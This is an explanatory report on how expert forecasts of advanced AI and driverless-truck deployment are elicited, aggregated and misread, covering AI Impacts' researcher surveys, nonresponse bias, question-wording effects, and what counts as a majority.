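# Expert Forecasts of Advanced AI Deployment: How They Are Elicited, How Dissent Is Weighed, and What a Majority Shows

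## What is being forecast and what counts as a majority

Expert forecasts of advanced AI estimate when AI systems will be able to do some kind of work and how widely people will use them for it. They come from AI researchers, economists, company staff and practised forecasters. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts 19 surveys on human-level machine intelligence, the earliest from 1972. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers up to its time, with 2,778 respondents in the autumn of 2023. Readers in government and business usually see the result as a single year, or as a sentence that begins "most experts think". That result depends on earlier choices about which event to ask about, what form the answers take and how to summarise them.

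### A working truck, a freight service and a driver's job

"When will trucks drive themselves?" has several correct answers, because the words fit several events.

A task is feasible once someone could build a system to do it, whether or not anyone uses that system. For 39 single tasks, Grace and colleagues told respondents to treat a task as feasible once "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", even if the lab would choose not to. For truck driver, one of four whole occupations in the same survey, machines had to do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. A truck that steers itself along an interstate meets the standard for a task. The occupation is harder to automate because drivers also deal with city streets, loading yards and breakdowns, and because the machine has to cost less than they do.

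Deployment is actual use at a stated scale. The American developer Aurora (2025) announced in May of that year that it had begun regular driverless deliveries for customers between Dallas and Houston and had completed 1,200 driverless miles. By the end of June 2026 the total was nearly 440,000 miles and the network had ten routes, according to Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*. A prediction of "commercial driverless freight by 2026" would therefore have been right, but a prediction of "driverless trucks in wide use by 2026" would have been wrong. Early that year Jacobs reported, in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*, that the company had 30 self-driving trucks, ten of them fully driverless, and 2025 revenue of $3 million.

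Some of the limits on the number have little to do with the software's ability to drive. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* reports that in July 2026 the truck makers Paccar and Volvo had still not fully approved running without a human observer on board, although Aurora maintained that the observer took no part in the driving. Aurora's manufacturing partner was also still working up to a rate of 1,000 trucks a year.

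When most people think about the effect on society, they think of drivers' jobs. O*NET OnLine's *Oregon Employment Trends*, which carries national projections from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, shows the number of heavy-truck drivers in the United States rising 4%, from 2,235,100 in 2024 to 2,324,400 in 2034. An earlier edition of the Bureau's *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* page also projected 4% growth, counting from 2022. These forecasts may prove wrong, but they don't conflict with the driverless trucks on the road to Houston, because ten trucks are too few to make a visible difference to two million jobs.

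*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinctions for AI as a whole. (Language models drafted most of this report for RAND, an American policy research organisation, and the human authors checked it.) First a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then firms build it into widely used products, and after that productivity, labour markets or national security measurably change. AI researchers typically forecast the capability, while economists forecast the change in the economy. A researcher who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. AGI here means roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at human level.

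The gap between the stages has no standard length, so forecasters can't get a deployment date by adding a fixed number of years to a feasibility date. Sarma and colleagues cite electricity, which brought productivity gains in American manufacturing two to four decades after factories began to adopt it, and ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months.

Even careful readers confuse feasibility with adoption. The surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor (FAOL) for the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Yet Sarma and colleagues describe the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents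 may have made the same mistake, which Grace and colleagues list as one possible reason why the combined date for FAOL was about 70 years later than the one for HLMI.

### From three answers to a curve

An elicited forecast is a number that an expert gives in reply to a set question. For an event, the organisers can fix the year and ask for a probability, or fix the probability and ask for a year. Grace and colleagues did each with half of their respondents: one half usually gave the chance that a milestone would come within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the other half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. (The choice affects the answers, as the discussion of wording will show.)

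Experts forecast an amount by giving quantiles. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The panel's median answers for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 9%, 18% and 28%. An expert who gives those answers sees a one in four chance that the share will be below 9%, equal chances that it will be above or below 18%, and a one in four chance that it will exceed 28%.

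Three such points are enough to sketch everything the expert believes about the date of an event. The tool is a cumulative distribution, a curve that shows for each year the probability that the event has happened by then. It can only rise with time, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050; Zhang and colleagues dropped 12 responses that broke this rule. The usual choice is a gamma curve,

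$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}}\int_0^{t}x^{k-1}e^{-x/\theta}\,dx ,$$

where $t$ is the number of years from the survey, $k$ sets the shape and $\theta$ stretches the curve along the time axis. ($\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which here only makes the curve level off at 1.) A computer tries values of $k$ and $\theta$ until the curve passes as near as possible to the expert's three points $(t_i,p_i)$, that is, until $\sum_i (F(t_i)-p_i)^2$ is as small as it can be.

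Suppose an expert in 2026 gives a milestone a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 12 and 90% within 24. The best fit has $k$ near 3 and $\theta$ near 4.5 years. The fitted curve gives a 60% chance by 2040, a figure the expert never stated.

Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so it cannot represent the view of an expert who thinks the event may never happen. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues warn against reading much into the far end of the curves. The fit is more reliable near the three dates the expert gave.

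### Two kinds of spread

Five invented experts, all answering in 2026, forecast when driverless trucks will carry a tenth of American long-haul freight, which is a question about deployment. Expert A is from the example above. The last column comes from a gamma curve fitted to each row.

| Expert | 10% chance by | 50% chance by (median) | 90% chance by | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2031 | 2038 | 2050 | 60% |
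| B | 2030 | 2039 | 2056 | 54% |
| C | 2032 | 2039 | 2050 | 56% |
| D | 2040 | 2056 | 2081 | 10% |
| E | 2045 | 2066 | 2099 | 4% |

Within-expert uncertainty is the width of a single row. Expert A's range spans 19 years, from 2031 to 2050, and Expert E's spans 54. Between-expert disagreement is the difference between rows. The earliest median is 2038 and the latest is 2066, 28 years later.

One can put both on the same scale. Draw an expert at random, then draw a date from that expert's curve. The variance of the result splits exactly into two parts,

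$$\operatorname{Var}(T)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\sigma_i^2+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2 ,$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of expert $i$'s curve and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the five means. The left-hand sum measures the experts' own doubt and the right-hand sum their disagreement. For the table they come to about 194 and 148 (in squared years), so doubt makes up 57% of the total and disagreement 43%. Real panels can look much like this. Murphy and colleagues made the same calculation and found 53% and 47% for the question on work hours, and 49% and 51% across all the questions on which their experts could express uncertainty.

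The split matters because very different panels can produce the same total. Five experts might all name 2039 but be very unsure of it, or each might be certain of a different year. Comparing their reasons could narrow the spread in the second case, but it would do much less in the first, where the experts already agree and are unsure.

The forecasts also overlap more than the medians suggest, and neither camp regards the other's view as impossible. B belongs to the early group but gives a 10% chance to a date after 2056, D's median, and D gives a 10% chance to a date no later than 2040.

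A confidence interval around a survey's combined forecast measures how precisely the sample estimates the population's average view. The interval in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey was narrower than in 2022. They attribute this to the larger sample and say that respondents' predictions had not converged.

### Three things people call a majority

Three of the five experts have a median date before 2040, so a majority expects the milestone by then. But the mean of the probabilities in the table's last column is 37%, so the panel's average forecast is that the milestone will probably not arrive by then. The two results differ because a head count ignores how far each expert is from 50%. A, B and C are only slightly above it, at 54% to 60%, while D and E are far below it.

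A plain vote can give yet another result. If the organisers ask "Will it happen by 2040, yes or no?", the result matches the count of medians only if everybody says yes at anything better than even odds, and the question doesn't specify that threshold. If these experts say yes only to things they think at least two-thirds likely, all five vote no, even though three of them think the milestone more likely than not.

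Published results mix these measures, sometimes with identical numbers. In Murphy and colleagues' paper, 23% of experts have a median forecast of at least 90% for AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. That figure is a head count. In the same paper, experts on average assign a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 will best match a "rapid" scenario. This second figure is a mean probability, so it does not mean that 23% of experts expect rapid progress.

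Some head counts use a probability threshold far below 50%. Grace and colleagues report that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Even the highest figure doesn't show that half of respondents expected such an outcome.

The combined probability also depends on the pooling rule, the formula that turns many forecasts into one. The mean of the last column is 37%, but the median is 54%. The effect of these rules on dissenters needs a separate discussion.

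### What a single date leaves out

The choice of method also affects the result when the table is reduced to a single year. The median of the five medians is 2039, while the average of the five curves crosses 50% in about 2044. Grace and colleagues combine forecasts by this second kind of averaging, as did the 2016 survey in the same series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017).

The 2039 figure doesn't reflect how late the minority's forecasts are. It would stay the same if E changed 2066 to 2200. The 2044 figure does respond to D and E, but it isn't close to any expert's own forecast, since no expert's median falls between 2039 and 2056. Similarly, the headline forecast in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* was a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, while Asian respondents expected it in 30 years and North Americans in 74.

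D and E dissent by expecting a later date, but dissenters in arguments about AGI often expect an earlier one. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the largest AI laboratories, expect AGI to arrive in one to four years.

How probable such a minority's view is and how much it should count in a decision are separate questions. The first depends on evidence about whether the majority knows something the minority doesn't, whether the majority's members reached their view independently, and how often similar majorities have been right. The second depends on both the probability and the consequences of being wrong. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for an attack they think unlikely if it would be grave enough, without first settling the probability.

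An example shows how much the two questions can differ. Suppose a state government can spend $1 million now on retraining drivers, which will save it $20 million if driverless trucks carry a tenth of freight by 2040, and nothing otherwise. The spending is worthwhile if the probability is above 5%. A, B, C and D all put it higher than that, so all four should support the scheme, even though D thinks the early date improbable, and the government doesn't have to decide which of them is right. If the saving were only $2 million, the probability would have to exceed 50%. A government that goes by the count of medians would then pay for the scheme, but one that goes by the average would not.

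## Large surveys of AI researchers

Unlike the panel of five truck experts, a survey of thousands of AI researchers raises the question of whom the respondents represent. The organisers invite people from a list, called the sampling frame, and most people on it never reply. A date such as 2047 is therefore the combined forecast of the people who were on the list and chose to answer. How well it reflects the views of AI researchers in general depends on who is missing and whether they would have answered differently.

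### Two surveys outside the main series

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Sarma and colleagues count it among the field's major surveys. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by a date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI was less demanding than those in later surveys. They meant a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, whereas later surveys meant one that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

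In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published in 2018 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 524 (20%) took part in the survey, according to Grace and colleagues. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2060. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cautions that Zhang and colleagues had reworded many of the questions from an earlier survey, including the definition of HLMI. Comparing the 2060 date with Müller and Bostrom's does not show a trend, because the people surveyed and the question both changed.

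### Four rounds of nearly the same questions

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has come closest to asking the same questions in every survey. Katja Grace has led its survey four times, and her *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) describes the questions as almost identical each time. In 2016 her team invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the authors from the same two conferences. In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and wrote to every author whose address it could find.

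The team collected the fourth set of answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, the team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

| Survey | Where the invited authors had published | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
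|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | All six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | All six venues | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

(The sources differ by a year or two on some of the older dates. Grace and colleagues also give 2136 for the full automation of labor, or FAOL, in 2016, and Portfolio has 2059 for HLMI in 2022.)

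The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed in six years. It then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Grace and colleagues checked whether chance or the addition of four new venues could explain the 13-year shift. Chance is unlikely, since a test of the difference among respondents who named a year for a given probability gave a p-value of 0.0001. The new venues don't explain the shift either, since adding them changed the 2023 date for HLMI by only about three months.

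The 13-year jump could reflect researchers revising their views, newcomers arriving with earlier dates, or both. The surveys can't separate these explanations because each round drew a fresh sample from a fast-growing field. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so many of those who answered in 2023 had not been working in it in 2016. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, but they did so in 2019, before the jump.

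The shorter-range forecasts in Grace and colleagues are also much less dramatic than the headline one. They asked about 32 single tasks in the same words in 2022 and 2023. On average the 50% date came forward by one year, and for 11 of the tasks it moved back. Of the 18 tasks that date from 2016, 15 had later forecasts in 2023 than in 2016, even though the 50% date for HLMI had moved from 2061 to 2047. The early end of the HLMI curve had also moved back, with respondents giving a 10% chance by 2025 in the 2016 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey. Compared with 2016, researchers in 2023 were more cautious about the next few years and more confident about mid-century.

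The FAOL dates have swung more widely, partly because fewer people produce them. Each respondent sees only a random subset of the questions, and the FAOL date came from 97 people in 2016, 202 in 2022 and 774 in 2023. In December 2024 it was still 56 years later than the HLMI date. Most of that gap probably comes from how the team framed the questions, which the next section discusses. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the HLMI result has had far more publicity. It pools the 2023 HLMI and FAOL answers with a different method and gets a combined 50% date of 2073.

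The fourth round's results appeared 21 months after researchers answered the survey. The headline forecast had once shifted by 13 years in less time, so 2042 is best read as what researchers thought at the end of 2024.

### The people who did not reply

For the 2023 survey, Grace's team gathered about 21,800 names from the six venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 messages bounced, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people answered at least one question. Grace defends this 15% response rate as normal or better for a survey of this kind. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. She also cites a recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues that had a 4% response rate.

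A normal response rate can still go with a large bias. Let $r$ be the share of invited people who reply, $s$ the share of repliers who hold some view, and $q$ the share of non-repliers who hold it. Then the share among everyone invited is

$$p = r\,s + (1-r)\,q .$$

Suppose 60% of respondents expect HLMI before 2050. If the response rate $r$ is 15%, they make up only 9% of everyone invited. If 45% of non-respondents share their view, the total is 47%, which is not a majority. Inviting more people at the same response rate would not help, because the formula does not include sample size. A larger sample makes the estimate of $s$ more precise but adds no information about $q$.

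The team therefore tried to limit how much researchers' opinions affected whether they replied. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". An offer of $50 clearly raised the response rate in a pilot, so the team offered it to everyone for a survey that took about 16 minutes. The payment gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. The team also sent at least four reminders.

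It also tested the 2023 data for bias in several ways. People who quit partway could have distorted the results, but 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and the average question got an answer from 96% of those who saw it. Another 492 people, about 15% of everyone who opened the survey, answered nothing. Grace argues that many of them probably left before they reached any mention of extinction.

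The most informative test compared 369 people who replied with 589 who did not, using public information about them. Industry researchers were 61% as common among the repliers as among the non-repliers, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate, and people who had studied in Asia at 84%. The people who had studied in Asia expect HLMI earlier, so their lower response rate should make the survey's date slightly too late. They made up 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and would have made up about 46% if they had replied at the average rate. Their dates were 11 years earlier than other people's, so correcting for this would make the survey's date earlier by roughly 7% of 11 years, or less than one year.

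For the other groups, Grace and colleagues found no significant link between membership and the expected date of HLMI. To test for effects of citations and years in the field, they split respondents into quarters of 36 to 65 people. However, these forecasts vary so much that groups of that size could differ by several years without the difference reaching significance.

Critics have worried most about a different bias, that people alarmed about AI are more likely to reply. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers probably reply more often. But only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. Among those who had given the subject little or no thought, the median probability of human extinction or a similar catastrophe was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that respondents with a strong interest in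 the subject did not produce the 5% median. The result does not carry over to forecasts of dates, because someone can be unworried about advanced AI and still expect it soon.

None of these tests can detect a difference in opinion between repliers and non-repliers whose recorded traits are similar. To look for one, Grace suggests paying a random group much more than $50, so that more of the reluctant take part, and seeing whether the answers change. In 2024 she also gave people a link to say why they were declining. Twelve used it, and two of them included an objection to what such research might lead to among their reasons. Twelve replies are too few to show how common that motive is.

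Such tests are even more important for the fourth survey, because its response rate fell by a third and the team then dropped nearly a quarter of the replies. The reassuring results from 2023 may not apply to it.

### The people who were never on the list

A comparison of respondents with non-respondents covers only people in the sampling frame, so it excludes researchers who don't publish at the six venues.

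Many AI researchers work at the companies that build the most capable systems. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks these researchers are probably under-represented, because their employers have published less and less at the venues from which the team draws names. These researchers have seen unreleased systems and internal results, so under-representing them leaves out information as well as opinions. It probably also makes the survey's headline date later, since the leaders of these companies give very early dates in public. But those leaders have products to sell and investors to persuade, and their staff may not agree with them.

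Other ways of reaching company staff can also produce unrepresentative samples. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and had published 12 of the interviews by the autumn of 2026. Palisade acknowledges that the group is not representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were the most likely to agree, and safety teams were overrepresented.

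The surveys may also be biased in the other direction. Sarma and colleagues point out that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can do. Someone who thought machine learning was a dead end would be less likely to make a career of it and publish at NeurIPS. This would make the headline date too early. The evidence does not show which of the two effects is larger, so a reader can't correct the date by adding or subtracting a few years.

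The sampling frame also leaves out nearly everybody whose work concerns deployment, including managers who buy software, insurers, trade unionists, regulators and lawyers. This is reasonable for a question about feasibility, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI's path. It becomes a problem when readers treat the answers as a forecast of use, because a machine-learning researcher may have a well-founded view of when software could drive a truck but no special knowledge of when Paccar and Volvo will let it run without an observer on board.

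Even the feasibility questions go beyond the respondents' field, because HLMI and FAOL both require machines to be cheaper than workers in jobs the respondents have never done. One result suggests that familiarity affects the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over, the largest group of answers (91) named jobs in computing and mathematics, ahead of the sciences (77) and health care (56). Respondents also put AI researcher last, after surgeon, among the four occupations with their own forecasts. They may be right, since a machine that can do AI research could help to automate everything else, and they know better than most how hard their work is. But a panel of surgeons, who know the hard parts of surgery, might well have reversed the order.

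### Where respondents went to university

If forecasts came mainly from technical knowledge, they should vary with signs of it, such as citations and time in the field. In the 2023 survey, neither had a significant effect on the forecast HLMI date, though the groups were small, as already mentioned. The region where respondents took their first degree did have a significant effect, with those who had studied in Asia expecting HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined.

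The same pattern appeared in 2016, when the gap between Asian and North American respondents was 44 years, and again in 2022. It persisted even though the overall date shifted a lot and the venues changed. These researchers publish at the same conferences and can read the same papers, so it is hard to attribute the difference to one group having better evidence about AI. The two groups may have different attitudes to technology in general, or may interpret the terms differently because some respondents read them in a second language, but the survey results are not enough to tell which.

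If the share of Asian-trained respondents rose from 39% to 50%, the headline date would be only a little over a year earlier. The finding matters more for how to treat disagreement. When two researchers give different dates, part of the difference may come from their backgrounds, and a detailed argument about algorithms would not change that part.

### A 76% majority with no date

In 2025, a panel convened by the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey with 475 respondents. Of these, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Scaling up roughly means building larger models and training them with more data and computing power.

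The 76% includes both researchers who think that current methods will fail to produce AGI but that someone will find a better method by 2035, and researchers who think AGI is impossible. The figure is therefore not a forecast that AGI is far away, though people often quote it as one.

A small poll from October 2026 shows that researchers can doubt today's methods and still give early dates for AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, and 52.4% of them said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 66% said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Because the two groups add up to more than 100%, at least 19 people must have given both answers. The poll is too small to measure opinion in the field precisely.

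The AAAI majority's view would be hard to score even if the question had included a deadline, because the question did not list which approaches counted as current or how much change would make one new. Suppose a company announces AGI in 2032, with a system that combines a much larger language model, a new training method and a separate memory. The minority could sincerely credit scaling, and the majority the new parts.

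They might also disagree about whether the system was AGI. The researchers in the Cybernews poll all received the same definition, but 22.3% thought that AGI already existed and 3.9% thought nobody could ever build it. If no AGI appears, the dispute is no easier to settle, because supporters of scaling can always say that the models are still too small.

The percentage also gives little idea of how confident the majority was. In one of their questions, Grace and colleagues defined "unlikely" as a probability between 10% and 40%. If AAAI's respondents understood the word similarly, the 76% might have put the chance at 30% on average, and the other 24% might have put it at 70%. The mean for the whole group would then be about 40%, not far from even odds, despite the three-to-one majority.

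AAAI could have made the claim testable by asking for the probability that a system would pass a named set of tests by the end of a given year, and then for the same probability if developers used only a listed set of methods. Respondents would have found these questions more tedious. The 76% is still useful evidence about which research directions the community trusts, and a funding agency could reasonably give it weight when deciding whether to support alternatives to large models.

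### Opinion in the field and accuracy

A survey with a known sampling frame and a reported response rate can settle disputes about what researchers believe. In an example from Grace, thousands of answers from researchers who published at the main conferences show that people were wrong to say that nobody who works in AI worries it could end in catastrophe.

The surveys also record disagreement among researchers. Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of high-level machine intelligence, and 46% said a moderate amount and 10% said a lot. The 2023 analysis counted answers of "never" as 100 million years instead of discarding them.

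Grace and colleagues acknowledge reasons the forecasts may be inaccurate. Their respondents study AI but have no particular skill in forecasting, and only 7.6% had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI might arrive. The forecasts differ so much that most must be far wrong whatever happens, although an average of many poor guesses can still be good if the errors cancel out.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time, which allows a limited cross-check. An area that had covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need 15 more at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for FAOL. This supports the earlier date if respondents judged their areas correctly. But both figures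 come from the same people, who could be wrong about both, and human-level performance in most separate areas need not produce a machine that can do every task.

The headline dates cannot be used to test the forecasts for many years. If HLMI has not arrived by 2042, the December 2024 respondents will not have been wrong, because they gave that outcome a 50% chance.

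## How the wording of a question changes the forecast

The 2047 date for HLMI in the 2023 survey is an average over two versions of the question. Respondents who named years put the 50% point in 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it in 2057. Grace and colleagues assigned respondents to the versions at random, so the difference comes from the form of the question or, less plausibly, from chance.

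### Naming a year or giving a probability

Each respondent was randomly assigned one of two versions, with equal probability, for the whole survey. In the fixed-probabilities version, people named the years by which a milestone would reach set probabilities. In the fixed-years version, they gave probabilities for set periods, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years. (Other milestones used 50 years instead of 40. The 40 began as a mistake in an earlier round, and the team kept it to keep the rounds comparable.) The averaged curve for HLMI reached 50% after 17 years among the 875 people with fixed probabilities, and after 34 years among the 837 people with fixed years. Fixed years also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

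Grace and colleagues do not explain the effect, but one plausible cause is that the fixed-probabilities version makes it harder to express doubt that HLMI will ever arrive. In the fixed-years version, an expert with this doubt can give HLMI a 40% chance within 40 years and leave the rest open. In the fixed-probabilities version, the same expert is asked for the year by which the chance reaches 90%, even if they believe no such year exists. They can write "never", but if they enter a year just to answer the question, their curve will be much earlier.

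Some people may also have misunderstood the fixed-years version. Its three probabilities are cumulative, so the figure for 40 years should include the chance that HLMI arrives in the first 10. Suppose someone instead divides 100% among the three periods and enters 20%, 30% and 50%. They mean that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, but the fitted curve will reach 50% at about 40 years. The team discarded answers that added up to 100% only when the same person had given impossible, falling probabilities to another question, so some misread answers may remain in the data. Such misreadings would have to be very common to explain the whole difference.

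Researchers on average thought HLMI more likely than not by 2050 when the question fixed the probabilities, but less likely than not when it fixed the years. Wording can also change how many experts expect a milestone by a given date. In the invented panel of truck experts, A, B and C have median dates 12 or 13 years away, so three out of five expect the milestone before 2050. Suppose the experts' beliefs stayed the same, but a different version of the question doubled the number of years to each median date, as it did for the averaged HLMI forecast. Those three medians would move to between 2050 and 2052, and nobody on the panel would expect the milestone before 2050.

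Comparisons between survey rounds are more reliable than the dates themselves, because a bias that is the same in both rounds cancels out. Among people who named years, the 50% date for HLMI moved 12.5 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years), on a measure that reduces the influence of extreme answers. So the shift towards earlier dates is real, even though it is smaller than the difference between versions of the question.

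Another majority in the 2023 survey depended on which question people saw. Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power:

| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Gave at least a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 51% |
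| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

The lower figure for 100 years is reasonable, because a deadline makes any event less likely. But losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the figure for loss of control (51%) should not be higher than the figure for AI advances in general (47%). With samples of this size, the four-point difference could be chance. Still, only one of the three wordings supports the statement that most researchers see at least a 10% risk.

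### Every task or every occupation

The gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is about four times as large as the gap between the two versions of the HLMI question. The 2023 survey put FAOL at 2116, 69 years after HLMI, and the gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022. Both definitions require machines to work "better and more cheaply" than people, but HLMI applies this to "every task" and FAOL to "all occupations". Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close.

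The gap is only ten years at the early end of the curves, where respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. The 50% dates are further apart partly because a group with very late forecasts can make the average curve reach 50% decades later. If 40% of respondents thought FAOL would take many centuries, the average would reach 50% only once the other 60% put the chance at 83%. So the gap of about 70 years between the 50% dates doesn't mean that a typical researcher would give two dates 70 years apart.

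The instruction to assume that science "continues without major negative disruption" appeared only in the HLMI question, so people who answered about FAOL could allow for wars, economic collapse or a ban on research. This could explain some of the gap, but probably not much of it. A straight line between the two published points on the HLMI curve, 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, gives about a 30% chance of HLMI by 2037. For disruption alone to lower that to the 10% given for FAOL, respondents would have to think it about two-thirds likely that disruption would stop progress within 14 years, and it is hard to believe that many did.

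People may also think about jobs differently from tasks. "Surgeon" brings to mind emergencies, colleagues and responsibility for a patient's life, while "every task" may bring to mind a list of ordinary activities. (Both definitions exclude aspects of work in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury.) The forecasts for single occupations support this explanation. In 2023, the combined 50% dates for surgeon and AI researcher were both later than the date for HLMI, although HLMI includes everything that surgeons and AI researchers do. Part of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates therefore appeared in answers people gave before they reached the FAOL question.

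The order of the questions may also matter. Before people gave a date for FAOL, they gave dates for four occupations, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last for machines to take over and gave a date for it. Someone who has just written 2120 for that occupation can't consistently give an earlier date for all occupations. People who answered about HLMI weren't prompted to think of the hardest case.

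The changes between rounds fit this explanation. Among respondents who named years, the forecast for the last occupation moved about 32 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 and the forecast for FAOL moved about 38 years earlier, while the truck driver forecast hardly changed. The confidence intervals for the two large changes are very wide, but FAOL answers do seem to follow the hardest job respondents can think of.

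Everyone who dated FAOL had first answered questions about single occupations, so the data can't separate the effect of those questions from the effect of the word "occupation". An experiment could separate them by putting the FAOL question first for a random half of its respondents. The organisers could also ask a random half of the HLMI group to name the hardest task they can think of before giving a date. If naming a hard task moved the HLMI date towards 2100, the 2047 date would be early in large part because people overlooked hard cases, and the later FAOL date would deserve more trust than it usually gets.

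### Reading FAOL as a deployment date

Sarma and colleagues treat FAOL as requiring deployment, which contradicts both its definition and the instruction to think of feasibility. Under the definition, an occupation counts as automatable once machines "could be built" to do it, even if no employer has bought one.

The dates 2047 and 2116 are both about what people could build, so the gap between them is not an estimate of how long adoption would take. It is easy to mistake 2116 for a deployment date, because "full automation of labor" sounds like a world in which nobody works. A government that made this mistake would conclude that researchers expect advanced AI to take about 70 years to spread through the economy, and it might then see little urgency in helping workers to prepare.

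If some respondents made the same mistake, the 2116 date mixes forecasts of two different events and is hard to use for either.

### A vote share reported as a probability

Murphy and colleagues run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers a new set of questions every month. One of the first questions described three levels of AI capability that the world might reach by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the "rapid" scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, and it can write a prize-worthy novel and run a robot that fixes the plumbing. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

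The question asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. So the 23% described earlier as a mean probability is actually an average predicted vote share.

Two experts can predict the same share for very different reasons. Suppose one is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to disagree. Another sees a 25% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that 80% of the panel would choose "rapid", and otherwise expects only 4% to choose it. The second expert's predicted share is also 23%, since

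$$0.25\times 80\% + 0.75\times 4\% = 23\% .$$

The first expert gives a majority for "rapid" no chance, and the second gives it a 25% chance. The predicted share of the panel choosing "rapid" is guaranteed to equal the probability of a majority only if the panel is certain to be unanimous.

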